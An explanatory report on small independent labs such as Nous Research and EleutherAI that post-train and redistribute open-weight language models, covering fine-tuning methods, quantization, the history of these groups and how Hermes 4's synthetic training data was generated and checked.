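# Independent labs that post-train and redistribute open-weight AI models

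## What independent post-training labs are

Independent post-training labs are small groups that take AI language models from larger organisations, train them further and publish the results for anyone to download. The starting models come from companies such as Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Meta, which have already paid for the most expensive part of the training. The lab then changes what the model is good at, how it writes or which requests it refuses. Nous Research, the best-known of these labs, began as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord and is now a funded company. Other labs consist of one person using a rented computer.

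Most of this work passes through Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts more than three million public models. According to Hugging Face (2026), models from independent or unaffiliated developers rose from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025. That category is much broader than post-training labs, but the figures give some idea of how much AI development now happens outside companies.

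### Two stages of training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers set the weights in two stages.

In pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model and, after each batch of predictions, adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with developers from 14 open projects, describes this as the most resource-intensive stage. It produces a base model, which has learned grammar and many facts but can only continue text. Asked for the capital of France, it may well continue with more quiz questions,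 because web pages often contain lists of them. The version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B without "Instruct" in its name is a base model in this strict sense. People also use the term loosely for whatever model a lab starts from, even one that already works as an assistant.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer supplies example prompts with good answers, such as a request to summarise a lease followed by a clear summary. The calculation is the same as in pre-training, except that usually only errors in predicting the answer's tokens count. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Refusals also come mostly from post-training. A model declines to help with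 culturing a dangerous pathogen because someone trained it to, and that behaviour is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

Post-training needs a model's existing weights, some new examples and computing power. It doesn't need the original training text or the developer's machines, so anyone who can download the weights can continue training the model. With a closed model such as Claude or GPT, the company keeps the weights, and customers send text to its servers and get text back.

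Post-training alone can improve a model's performance. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, describes Kimi K3.1 Pro on its Kimi blog as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3" and reports a rise from 55.95% to 61.2% on its internal test of long coding tasks. The weights of Kimi K3 had been public since July 2026, so an outsider could in principle have tried the same thing.

In practice a small lab would have struggled. Moonshot puts the model in the three-trillion-parameter class and says it used substantially more computing for post-training than before. Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, says post-training went from a fairly lightweight process to the main way to advance frontier models in 18 months. Outsiders can still redo post-training, but matching a large company's work has become much harder.

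The usual measure of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the weights. Pre-training a 27-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on one billion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10²⁰, which is 15,000 times less. Reinforcement learning takes more computation than this rule gives, because the model must also generate the answers that are scored in training.

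### Ways of changing a model

Even fine-tuning can be too expensive if it means updating every weight, which an adapter avoids. In the most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the developer freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together have 131,072, or about 0.8% as many. A developer who wants a model to draft in the style of a particular law firm can train and share just the thin matrices.

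Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used its large reasoning model R1 to generate worked solutions, then fine-tuned much smaller Qwen and Llama models on them. Merging means combining the weights of two or more fine-tunes of the same base model, for instance by averaging them, without any training.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A 27-billion-parameter model takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, more than any ordinary graphics card can hold. It shrinks to around 14 gigabytes at four bits per weight but loses some accuracy. The Hugging Face account huginnfork publishes 8-bit and 4-bit copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and set up the page for them before Alibaba had released the model.

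All of these produce derivatives, which can have derivatives of their own. For example, Alibaba made Qwen3.6-27B, a developer who publishes as migtissera fine-tuned it into a reasoning model called Tess-4-27B, and huginnfork then quantized Tess. Sources count derivatives differently, so their totals can differ a lot without any of them being wrong. Linåker and colleagues count quantized copies as derivatives. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) leaves out copies in the file formats people use to run models at home, because these would inflate the number of fine-tunes.

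A model card is the page that accompanies a model and describes its origin, training, tests and limits. On Hugging Face, a card can carry a tag naming the parent model, which for a fine-tune of Qwen3.6-27B would read "Qwen/Qwen3.6-27B". Lambert and Brand use these tags to trace which models descend from which. Publishers fill in their own cards, and this method fails when they omit the tag or get it wrong. European Union law calls someone in migtissera's position a downstream modifier, meaning a person or organisation that changes a general-purpose model someone else made.

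### Open weights and open source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Most of these models are not open source, although people often call them all that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more of open-source AI. As Linåker and colleagues summarise its definition, the developer must release the weights, the code and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it, all under open-source licences. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, requires the data itself.

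Few prominent models meet either standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data information that the Open Source Initiative requires. Lambert's examples of models that qualify come from research groups: Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), SmolLM from Hugging Face, and Marin from a community project of the same name. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because Nvidia has released much, but not all, of their training data.

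The missing training data is not much of an obstacle to fine-tuning a model, but it is more of a problem for evaluating the result. A lab that builds on Qwen cannot check whether Alibaba's training text contained the questions or answers of a benchmark on which the lab reports a high score.

### Who does this work

Volunteer collectives are the oldest kind of group in this field. Members meet online, divide the work of collecting data and training, and publish under a shared name. Some collectives have gone beyond post-training and pre-trained their own models, which few volunteers can afford. BigScience, which Hugging Face coordinated, brought together more than 1,000 contributors to make the BLOOM model using a French public supercomputer. Some collectives, such as Nous Research, have become start-ups after finding investors or customers.

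Lone developers work at a smaller scale but can be very quick. One who publishes as DavidAU announced a fine-tune of Qwen3.8-27B on Hugging Face, saying that it needs only a tenth to a half of the usual "thinking" tokens and does better on seven benchmarks. The developer took these measurements, as is normal for releases of this kind.

Other accounts mainly convert formats. They quantize a model or repackage it for a particular program, then upload the copy. Besides huginnfork, the most prominent is Unsloth. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face as calling it "a community account publishing quantized and fine-tuning-ready builds". Unsloth also makes fine-tuning software, which DavidAU used. Converters generally don't try to change a model's behaviour, but they decide which versions most people can run at home.

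Ai2 differs from independent post-training labs because it is a non-profit institute with paid researchers and pre-trains its own base models. The distinction is not strict, because Ai2 has also post-trained other people's models, including Llama 3.1 for Tülu 3. Non-profit status alone does not separate the two groups either. Lambert, who worked on both OLMo and Tülu, has since founded Trillium Labs, a non-profit devoted to post-training.

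Many companies also fine-tune open-weight models but keep the results to themselves. Cursor, which sells a code editor, built its Composer model by fine-tuning a large Chinese model, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. The technical work is much the same, but nobody outside Cursor can download Composer, test it freely or modify it further.

An independent lab is a small group that post-trains models it did not originally train, publishes them and belongs to no large AI company. These labs include collectives, lone developers and start-ups that grew out of communities. This report also covers converters, since they do much of the redistribution. Institutes like Ai2 and companies like Cursor serve as comparisons.

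### The starting models in late 2026

What a lab can achieve depends heavily on the model it starts from. The best open-weight models are now some months behind the strongest closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a composite index. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model overall, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American one, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Measured this way, the delay grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

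Other estimates are similar. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report, gives two to five months. The delay is longer in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put the best open-weight model of the time, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. All these figures compare only public models. The leading companies have stronger unreleased models, so open-weight models are further behind the real frontier.

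The gap also varies widely by task, as figures from Amazon (2026) show. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0 are public tests of coding agents, and Ultra Long Horizon is Amazon's internal test of very long tasks. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Maker | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Ultra Long Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Moonshot AI, China | 77.9 | 63.3 | 13.1 |
| Ergo (open) | Amazon, US | 74.2 | 46.2 | 20.5 |
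| GLM 5.3 (open) | Zhipu (Z.ai), China | 69.5 | 36.9 | 9.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small (open) | Thinking Machines Lab, US | 67.3 | 12.9 | 6.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 (open) | Mistral AI, France | 59.1 | 30.1 | 7.5 |
| Muse Spark Open (open) | Meta, US | 56.6 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Anthropic, US | 75.2 | 65.2 | 72.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | OpenAI, US | 71.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |

Kimi beats both closed models on DeepSWE, but no open-weight model reaches half of GPT-6 Astra's score on the very long tasks. Amazon ran most of these tests itself while it was launching Ergo, so its internal test, on which Ergo leads the open models, deserves some caution. The Terminal-Bench figure for Kimi is easier to trust because Moonshot's own result, 65.7%, is close to Amazon's.

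Chinese companies make many of the strongest models that these labs start from. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (华尔街见闻, 2026), a Chinese financial news report on Hugging Face's summer figures, says that most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones. The exceptions included Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Trinity-Large from the start-up Arcee AI. The count does not cover Ergo, which came out later.

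Most independent labs don't start from the models at the top of the table, though. A model with three trillion parameters takes up about 1,500 gigabytes even at four bits per weight, and training takes far more memory than running a model. Labs usually choose Alibaba's Qwen family, which comes in many sizes and accounted for 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations in February 2026 by Lambert and Brand's count. A lone developer can realistically fine-tune Qwen3.8-27B, but the result will generally be further from the frontier than the headline figures for open-weight models suggest.

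A lab of any size chooses a base model, gathers data and computing power, post-trains the model, and then publishes the weights with a model card. Other people redistribute the model, often after quantizing it, and others use it on their own machines or through a hosting service. For example, huginnfork's copy of Tess combines Alibaba's pre-training, migtissera's fine-tuning and huginnfork's quantization in a single file, and none of the three can control what someone who downloads it does with it.

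## How volunteer groups formed and became labs

EleutherAI, the oldest of these groups, set out to build a large model from scratch. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3 but kept its weights private, unlike those of the earlier GPT-2. A few hobbyists on a Discord server began discussing a public copy. One of them, Connor Leahy, had access to many of Google's TPU chips through a research programme. In July they opened their own server, which they soon renamed EleutherAI. In a retrospective on its first year, EleutherAI wrote that its founders had low expectations and, during the pandemic, plenty of free time.

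OpenAI hadn't released GPT-3's training text either, so the group built the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, and published it on New Year's Day 2021. Members had meanwhile trained two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They thought of these as practice and left them on their hard drives for months. When they released the models in March 2021, the interest surprised them. GPT-J, with six billion parameters, followed that June. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes its successor, GPT-NeoX-20B, as the largest English language model available to the public when it was released.

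All of these were base models in the strict sense, and hobbyists did their first post-training on them. Members of the KoboldAI community, who mostly wanted models for interactive fiction, tuned them and wrote software to run them at home. Pygmalion, a similar group, tuned GPT-J to play fictional characters in chats.

### Llama, Alpaca and Vicuna

In early 2023 a leak gave hobbyists much better models to start from. Meta announced LLaMA that February, offering the weights only to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta asked GitHub to remove a copy, but didn't deny the leak and continued to defend sharing models with researchers. Fortune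 (2023) reported that critics of open release feared misuse, while supporters thought the leak would push developers to build safeguards.

Ten days after the leak, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford showed in *Alpaca* that LLaMA could be turned into an assistant quickly and for little money. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people and used these as examples in prompts to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, which generated 52,000 new instructions with answers. Fine-tuning the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA on this data took three hours on eight graphics cards, and the whole project cost less than $600. Five student authors compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written each, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to text-davinci-003's 89. The test was small and covered only single replies, and the group noticed that Alpaca made up facts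 particularly often.

Students and academics at several universities released Vicuna at the end of the same month. They had fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a sharing website (LMSYS, *Vicuna*, 2023). Their headline claim of "90% ChatGPT quality" came from asking GPT-4 to mark answers to 80 questions, on which Vicuna scored 638 points and ChatGPT 693. The developers called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and they found GPT-4 unreliable at judging code and mathematics. These tests don't show that either model was as good as OpenAI's, but they convinced many hobbyists that training on a stronger model's answers was worth trying.

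Open Assistant got its examples from people instead. The German non-profit LAION started the project in 2022, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a website that split each conversation into small jobs. One volunteer wrote a question, another answered it as the assistant, and others rated and ranked the answers. More than 13,500 volunteers built a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Volunteers earned points and leaderboard places. Moderators used a "Trollboard" to find the contributors with the most complaints, and anyone caught pasting in ChatGPT's answers was banned.

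The resulting models had mixed scores. Fine-tuning raised Falcon-40B's average on seven standard benchmarks from 72.3 to 74.0 but left Pythia-12B's almost unchanged, at 60.28 compared with 60.33 before. The paper's claim of "consistent improvements" is therefore a little too strong. Most hobbyists generated answers with a commercial model instead, which was far easier than organising thousands of volunteers.

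### Nous Research

Karan Malhotra got into language models by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write like Edgar Allan Poe and H. P. Lovecraft. He was working with Open Assistant when he read about Alpaca. In Practical AI's *Data synthesis for SOTA LLMs*, a podcast interview from early 2024, he recalls wondering whether examples from GPT-4 would produce a better model than Alpaca's. A Twitter user called Teknium was already collecting such examples, so Malhotra contacted Teknium and offered graphics cards that Open Assistant was happy for him to use.

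They first fine-tuned Vicuna on their combined data, and the result was only "okay". They then started again from the original LLaMA, which gave them the first Hermes model. Malhotra remembers using between 50,000 and 100,000 examples. Hermes scored so well that people accused them of training on the benchmarks. Malhotra says they didn't know what benchmarks were, but GPT-4 could still have reproduced test questions from its own training text without their noticing.

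They had published Hermes under the name "Nous Research", after the Greek word for intellect. The organisation had two members when strangers asked to join. The two set up a private Discord server, which grew from about ten members to forty and later to around 5,000. The early volunteers included teenagers who hadn't been to college yet, engineers with well-paid jobs and older programmers who had sold a company.

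*Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup* (Schwartz, 2025) dates the start of Nous Research to 2022, but *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (Dina, 2026) dates it to 2023. Some members may have known each other earlier, but Hermes can't be older than Alpaca, which appeared in March 2023. Nous incorporated soon after Hermes came out and had its first outside investors by the time of Malhotra's interview.

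Other small projects worked similarly. Teknium released OpenHermes because some of the original Hermes data had never become public. Eric Hartford, a lone developer, trained his Dolphin models on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, after filtering out the refusals. Malhotra also liked that Hermes refused less often, since people could discuss subjects that OpenAI's models might refuse.

Nous went on to tune other companies' models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Yi. It built Hermes 3 (2024) and Hermes 4 (2025) on Llama 3.1, in sizes up to 405 billion parameters. Hermes 4 can reply immediately or write out its reasoning first. Nous also lists a later model that roughly matches the 70-billion-parameter Hermes 4 at half the size. It post-trained that model on Psyche, its network for training across computers in different places.

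Hermes Agent, which Nous released in February 2026, is a program that calls a language model of the user's choice, so people can use it without running a Hermes model. It runs on the user's own machine, remembers past projects and saves reusable instructions for tasks it has worked out how to do. Nous said in October that the software had been cloned more than 24 million times. One person or automated system can clone it many times, so the number of users is probably much lower. Nous also raised money that month to build a version for businesses.

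### How the groups organise

EleutherAI has no formal membership. Anyone can join its Discord server and read nearly all the research discussions. Phang and colleagues say that projects usually begin with one person running early experiments. If others are interested, that person recruits volunteers, asks for some of the group's shared computing power and may get a dedicated channel. Volunteers can leave as easily as they joined, and some lost interest or delivered their work late. Working in public also made it easy for outsiders to publish EleutherAI's ideas without credit.

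Nous is more selective. Malhotra told Practical AI that newcomers could see perhaps two channels. People the organisers knew got a developer role, which gave them access to more channels, and those with a record in a particular field could then join its projects. The main fields were data generation, training, agents and simulation. Nous restricted access partly to protect unreleased research. LAION did much of its research on a second, private server, according to Phang and colleagues.

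Many members know each other only by their usernames. Malhotra said nobody at Nous knew a volunteer's name, race or gender, just "Discord profile picture, Twitter profile picture". This makes it easier for a talented teenager to work alongside senior engineers, but people who download a model may not know who made it. Some contributors later became public figures. The people who ran EleutherAI from 2023 included Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit, whom members knew as AI_WAIFU and triggerhappygandi.

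At Nous, a model series generally belongs to one or two people. Teknium ran Hermes after the first version, and a volunteer known as LDJ made the Puffin models and, with a colleague, the Capybara models. Malhotra described members working independently with occasional progress checks, so whoever led a project probably had the most say over its release. EleutherAI keeps tighter control of software that many people depend on. One of its developers told Linåker and colleagues that the core team makes the final decisions on its two main software libraries, while members run other projects themselves. The same developer found BigScience's committees slow and inefficient. Hugging Face's chief science officer, rather than the volunteers, had the final say at BigScience.

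People joined for many reasons. Purohit came to EleutherAI annoyed that he couldn't get access to GPT-3, and friends he made there later helped him find his first stable job. Laurence Golding, a web developer, was bored, followed a link from Reddit and spent the next month collecting data. EleutherAI's leaders also wanted safety researchers to be able to study large models. Nous's account of its origins has changed somewhat. Malhotra had earlier described a fun project that unexpectedly took off, but in 2026 Nous's chief executive, Dillon Rolnick, wrote that it formed to resist the centralisation of AI. The two accounts are compatible, because Malhotra also remembered being frustrated when OpenAI closed off GPT-3.

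Of the 270 contributors who answered Open Assistant's survey, about 41% had never contributed to a community project before, and over 95% were glad they had taken part. But Kilcher and colleagues recruited respondents through the project's Discord channel, so people who had become bored and left were unlikely to answer. They report that 89% of annotators were male and that the median age was 26. This skew could affect how the models behave, because the volunteers' tastes determined which answers ranked highest.

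In early 2023, EleutherAI announced that it was becoming a non-profit institute because most contributors couldn't keep doing research on top of a forty-hour job. By then, more than twenty regular contributors were working on research full-time. Others, including Leahy, who co-founded the alignment company Conjecture, had already left to start new organisations.

### The interview study

Linåker and colleagues looked at a wider range of projects, interviewing 17 developers from 14 of them, typically for 30 to 60 minutes. They began with the 250 most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, limiting the search to families with more than 100 derivatives. This selection included no community-led projects, so the researchers added some they already knew, including EleutherAI and BigScience. One researcher sorted each transcript into themes and another checked the result. The main themes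 had stopped changing by the tenth interview, but the team continued interviewing to include more kinds of project.

Developers did most post-training internally, though they sometimes showed unfinished models to trusted partners, published their training examples or used shared benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to competition, the difficulty of the methods and the speed at which teams change their models. Collaboration became much more open once a model was public and anyone could adapt it.

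The interviewees' motives were social, economic and technical. Many wanted better models for neglected languages. SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, and SCB 10X, the innovation arm of a Thai bank, both adapted existing models, and SCB 10X said that this cost less than building its own. The study divides the projects into five types:

- projects that one company runs
- projects that one research institute runs
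- partnerships between several institutes
- grassroots projects with a non-profit sponsor
- grassroots projects with a company sponsor

The study leaves out Nous and lone developers because the researchers chose projects that had grown beyond hobbies. Its findings on post-training therefore mostly concern organisations that release their own base models. One of the four authors works at Hugging Face, which took part in the study. In the study's terms, Hermes would count as reuse after release, the stage where the researchers found the most openness. Nous's restricted channels suggest that volunteer labs can be quite closed while they work, even if they publish the results.

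### Tools and data that others adopted

The groups also made software, methods and datasets that proved useful well beyond their own models.

| Contribution | Makers | Purpose | Evidence of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN | Researchers at Nous and EleutherAI | Letting models read longer texts | DeepSeek used it to extend its V3 model |
| Axolotl | Wing Lian and the OpenAccess AI Collective | Fine-tuning software | Nous used it, according to Practical AI |
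| The Pile | EleutherAI | Text for pre-training | The Chinese institute BAAI trained on it, according to Linåker and colleagues |
| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | Pre-training software | Dozens of production users, by EleutherAI's estimate |
| LM Evaluation Harness | EleutherAI | Software for running benchmarks | Thousands of production users, by EleutherAI's estimate |
| Infinity Instruct | BAAI | Examples for post-training | Outsiders used it for over 130 models in three months, by BAAI's count |

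The evidence for YaRN is some of the strongest because a major developer has described using it. YaRN extends a model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Llama and many other models keep track of word order by rotating pairs of internal numbers. For a token at position m, pair i turns through an angle of m × θᵢ, where θᵢ = 10000^(−2i/d) and d is the number of values being rotated. In Llama 2, where d is 128, the fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 54,000.

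Llama 2's window was 4,096 tokens, so its slowest pair rotated less than a tenth of a turn in training. A longer text produces angles that did not occur in training, and the model's output breaks down. An earlier solution, position interpolation, divides every position by the same factor. Doubling the window, for example, means halving the positions, which keeps the angles within the trained range. But this also slows down the fast pairs, which help the model tell neighbouring words apart.

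YaRN slows the pairs that complete less than one turn in the original window, leaves alone those that complete more than 32, and blends the two approaches for those in between. It also slightly corrects how sharply the model focuses on particular words, and the model then undergoes a short round of further training. EleutherAI's *Extending the RoPE* covers both methods. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes using YaRN to extend the model's window from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000 in two stages. According to Malhotra, the YaRN researchers began the work before they joined Nous, which gave them donated computing power and a place to collaborate.

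Axolotl is less original but saves a lot of work. A developer lists the starting model, dataset and training settings in a file, and the software handles the rest. Malhotra admitted it had bugs but thought it was probably the best general-purpose option at the time.

### Why the groups went different ways

From 2024, the labs had less and less in common. Nous put much of its effort into an agent but also developed Psyche, hoping to train large models on other people's spare computers. DavidAU and migtissera still publish fine-tunes under their own usernames. Arcee AI, a US start-up that had adapted other companies' models for businesses, began training its own from scratch.

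Arcee's largest model, Trinity-Large-Thinking, has about 400 billion parameters. It processes each token with only four of its 256 specialised sub-networks, called experts, so only about 13 billion parameters are active per token. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports that Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion tokens, using 2,048 graphics processors for 33 days. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, training took around 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 8,000 times as much as fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens.

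Pre-training also brought problems that fine-tuners rarely face. In early runs, some experts stopped receiving tokens and the model stopped improving. The existing balancing method corrected by the same amount whether an expert was slightly or badly overloaded. Arcee designed a new method that scales the correction to the imbalance, and made five other changes at the same time. The final run was stable, but it is hard to tell how much each change helped.

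One explanation for the split is that the companies behind base models became much better at post-training. The original LLaMA had no official assistant version, so even a simple fine-tune gave people something new. In an LMSYS test marked by GPT-4, LLaMA-13B scored 513 points and Vicuna 694. A small lab now usually has to improve on an assistant that a large company has already trained extensively, and Lambert's account of how post-training has grown suggests that this is much harder. Arcee's experience also suggests this. Even after paying for pre-training, it had to cut post-training short because its time on the cluster was limited.

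This can't be the whole explanation. In early 2024, before reasoning models made post-training much more demanding, Malhotra was already planning to sell tools that would work with a free Hermes. Nous also had a more immediate reason not to sell its models. It had trained them on GPT-4's outputs, and OpenAI's terms forbid using those outputs to build competing products. An agent that works with any model avoids this problem and doesn't require Nous to beat Alibaba or Moonshot at post-training.

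Arcee took on Trinity, a project even more expensive than post-training, because it wanted to offer a strong open model from outside China. Better competition in post-training does not explain that decision. Arcee's technology chief, Lucas Atkins, called Trinity the strongest such model yet "on many axes". Its results against Claude Opus 4.6 were uneven. Trinity scored 91.9 to Opus's 93.3 on PinchBench, a test of agents, but only 76.3 to 89.2 on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Arcee may care more about offering a capable American alternative to Qwen than about matching the best closed models.

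Lone developers have less need to beat the original model overall. DavidAU's fine-tune of Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, aims to use fewer thinking tokens, and role-play groups care more about convincing characters than coding scores. Large companies may have little interest in such narrow improvements, and an individual can make them without investors or staff.

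## How a small lab post-trains an open model

Nous Research released Hermes 4 in August 2025, in sizes of 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters. It is one of the best-documented models from any small lab. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the data, the training settings and some experiments that went wrong. Nous post-trained the models entirely with supervised fine-tuning. Other small labs train an adapter to save money, or add preference training or reinforcement learning.

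### Choosing a base model

The two larger versions of Hermes 4 started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and the smallest from Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. The model card, Nous Research's *Hermes-4-14B*, names the "Base" version of Qwen, which Alibaba had not turned into an assistant. Starting from this version lets a lab decide how its assistant behaves, but the lab then has to teach the model everything that Alibaba's post-training would have taught. Hermes 4 14B scored lower than Alibaba's assistant version on AIME'24, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, with 55.4% against 77.5%.

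Llama 3.1 was already a year old when Hermes 4 came out. For Hermes 4.3, Nous Research switched to Seed-OSS-36B, from the Chinese company ByteDance. *The Next Phase of Psyche* explains that this model was better than Llama at reasoning and using tools, could handle very long texts, and was small enough to run on a good home computer. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that Hermes 4.3 nearly matches a Hermes 4 model twice its size. ByteDance's pre-training is probably part of the reason.

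### Generating examples with DataForge

The Hermes 4 dataset has about five million examples and 19 billion tokens, including much of the older Hermes 3 data. Hermes 3 used only 390 million tokens. About 3.5 million of the new examples contain written-out reasoning before the answer, and 1.6 million don't. The reasoning examples are around five times as long on average, so they make up roughly 90% of the text.

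The model card gives a larger figure, 60 billion tokens, which probably counts repeats. Training took 9,000 steps, each with 384 sequences of 16,384 tokens. That comes to about 57 billion tokens, or almost three passes through the data.

Even Open Assistant's thousands of volunteers would have struggled to write this much by hand. Nous generated most of its new examples with other language models and built a program called DataForge to organise the work.

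DataForge consists of many small steps, most of which call a language model. The programmer specifies what each step needs as input and what it produces, so the software can connect any step to another that accepts its output. It creates an example by taking a random path through the steps.

Nous starts with passages from a large public collection of web text. It removes passages that are too similar in meaning to others, then uses a language model to filter out incomplete or badly formatted ones. DataForge then picks another type of document at random, and a model rewrites the passage in that form. For example, a Wikipedia article might become a rap song.

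The next step is to pick a type of instruction and have a model write one. The instruction might include the song and ask for an analysis of its rhetoric, or it might be a programming problem inspired by the song that never mentions it. A model with a prompt designed for that type of instruction then writes the answer.

Finally, another model judges the instruction and answer together. Its rubric depends on the type of instruction but usually covers coherence, relevance, complexity, style and tone. If the answer fails, DataForge revises it and the model judges it again. DataForge discards the example if the answer still fails after a set number of attempts. Nous also trains Hermes to write instructions and judge answers, using the intermediate steps of successful examples.

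Web text doesn't cover every kind of request, so Nous used two other methods to fill gaps. In the first, a model divides a subject into smaller and smaller parts, then writes prompts for each. Working from a list of output formats, the model wrote a request for five multiple-choice questions about the periodic table, with the options in one computer format and the whole answer in another. In the second method, a model imitates an invented person. As someone who managed disease outbreaks on poultry farms, the model wrote a curt, badly typed message asking for help with a slow disease-tracking dashboard. DeepSeek's R1 could then supply the reasoning and the answer.

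Language models can recognise their own writing and tend to rate it more highly, so Nous always used a judge with different weights from the model that wrote the answer. This is a sensible precaution but doesn't remove the problem, because models with different weights can still write in much the same way, particularly if their training data was similar. The rubrics include style and tone, so any such bias will affect which answers end up in the dataset.

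Judges can also miss factual mistakes. Fine-tuning treats every token of the example answer as correct, so if the teacher gives the wrong date for a treaty and the judge accepts the answer, training makes the model more likely to repeat the error. Teknium and colleagues give no estimate of how often this happened.

### Checking answers with Atropos

Nous did not need a judge when a program could check the answer. It used rejection sampling, in which a model attempts a task several times and the lab keeps only the attempts that pass. Even a fairly weak model can produce good training data this way. If it solves a problem 20% of the time, it has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.8⁸) of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts.

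The checks ran in Atropos, Nous's software for managing tasks and scoring answers. Each task has a verifier, a small program that checks whether an answer is acceptable. Nous used roughly a thousand verifiers. The largest group probably came from InternBootcamp, a public collection of about 1,000 types of reasoning problem, which supplied 70,000 of the accepted answers. Nous often kept several different solutions to the same problem so that Hermes would learn more than one way to solve it.

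Other tasks tested whether the model could follow a format. The model might have to write a reply in which every fifth word is French, which a program can check by counting. In another task, it had to follow a given set of rules when producing data in JSON, a common format for exchanging information between programs. Nous also added mistakes to valid JSON, such as a number outside the permitted range, and had the model repair them.

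A verifier that checks only the final answer generally cannot detect bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result. This matters because Nous trains Hermes on the reasoning as well as the answer. Verifiers can also be too strict. For tasks that require calling an outside tool, Nous required the model's call to match the original exactly, so a different call that worked just as well would fail.

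In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) ran into the second problem when grading mathematics. Their rule-based checker marked a noticeable share of correct answers as wrong, so they had a language model review every answer the checker rejected. This recovers some correct answers but again requires trusting a model's judgement.

### Supervised fine-tuning

As usual in supervised fine-tuning, Nous counted only the assistant's tokens towards the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

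L = −(1/N) Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to it given all the tokens before it. The mask mₜ is 1 if the assistant wrote the token and 0 if the token belongs to the user's message or the instructions. N is the number of tokens with a mask of 1. Each of these tokens adds 0.69 to the sum if the model assigned it a probability of 50%, and 0.11 if the probability was 90%.

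Without the mask, the model would also learn to imitate users. In Hermes 3's training data, 270 million of the 390 million tokens counted toward the loss after masking (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024, *Hermes 3 Technical Report*).

Examples vary greatly in length, but graphics processors work best on sequences of equal length. The simplest solution is to fill the empty space with dummy tokens, but the model learns nothing from them. Nous instead packed several examples into each sequence. It sorted them from longest to shortest and put each one into the first sequence with enough room.

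Suppose five examples have 10,000, 9,000, 6,000, 5,000 and 2,000 tokens, and each sequence holds 16,384 tokens. Giving each example its own sequence would leave 61% of the space empty. Nous's method puts the first and third examples in one sequence and the other three in another, leaving only about 2% empty. In practice, Nous filled more than 99.9% of the space this way. It also prevented the model from attending to other examples in the same sequence, so that one example wouldn't affect the answer to an unrelated one.

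Nous trained all three sizes on 192 of Nvidia's B200 processors, and the 405B model took about 16 times as many processor hours as the 14B.

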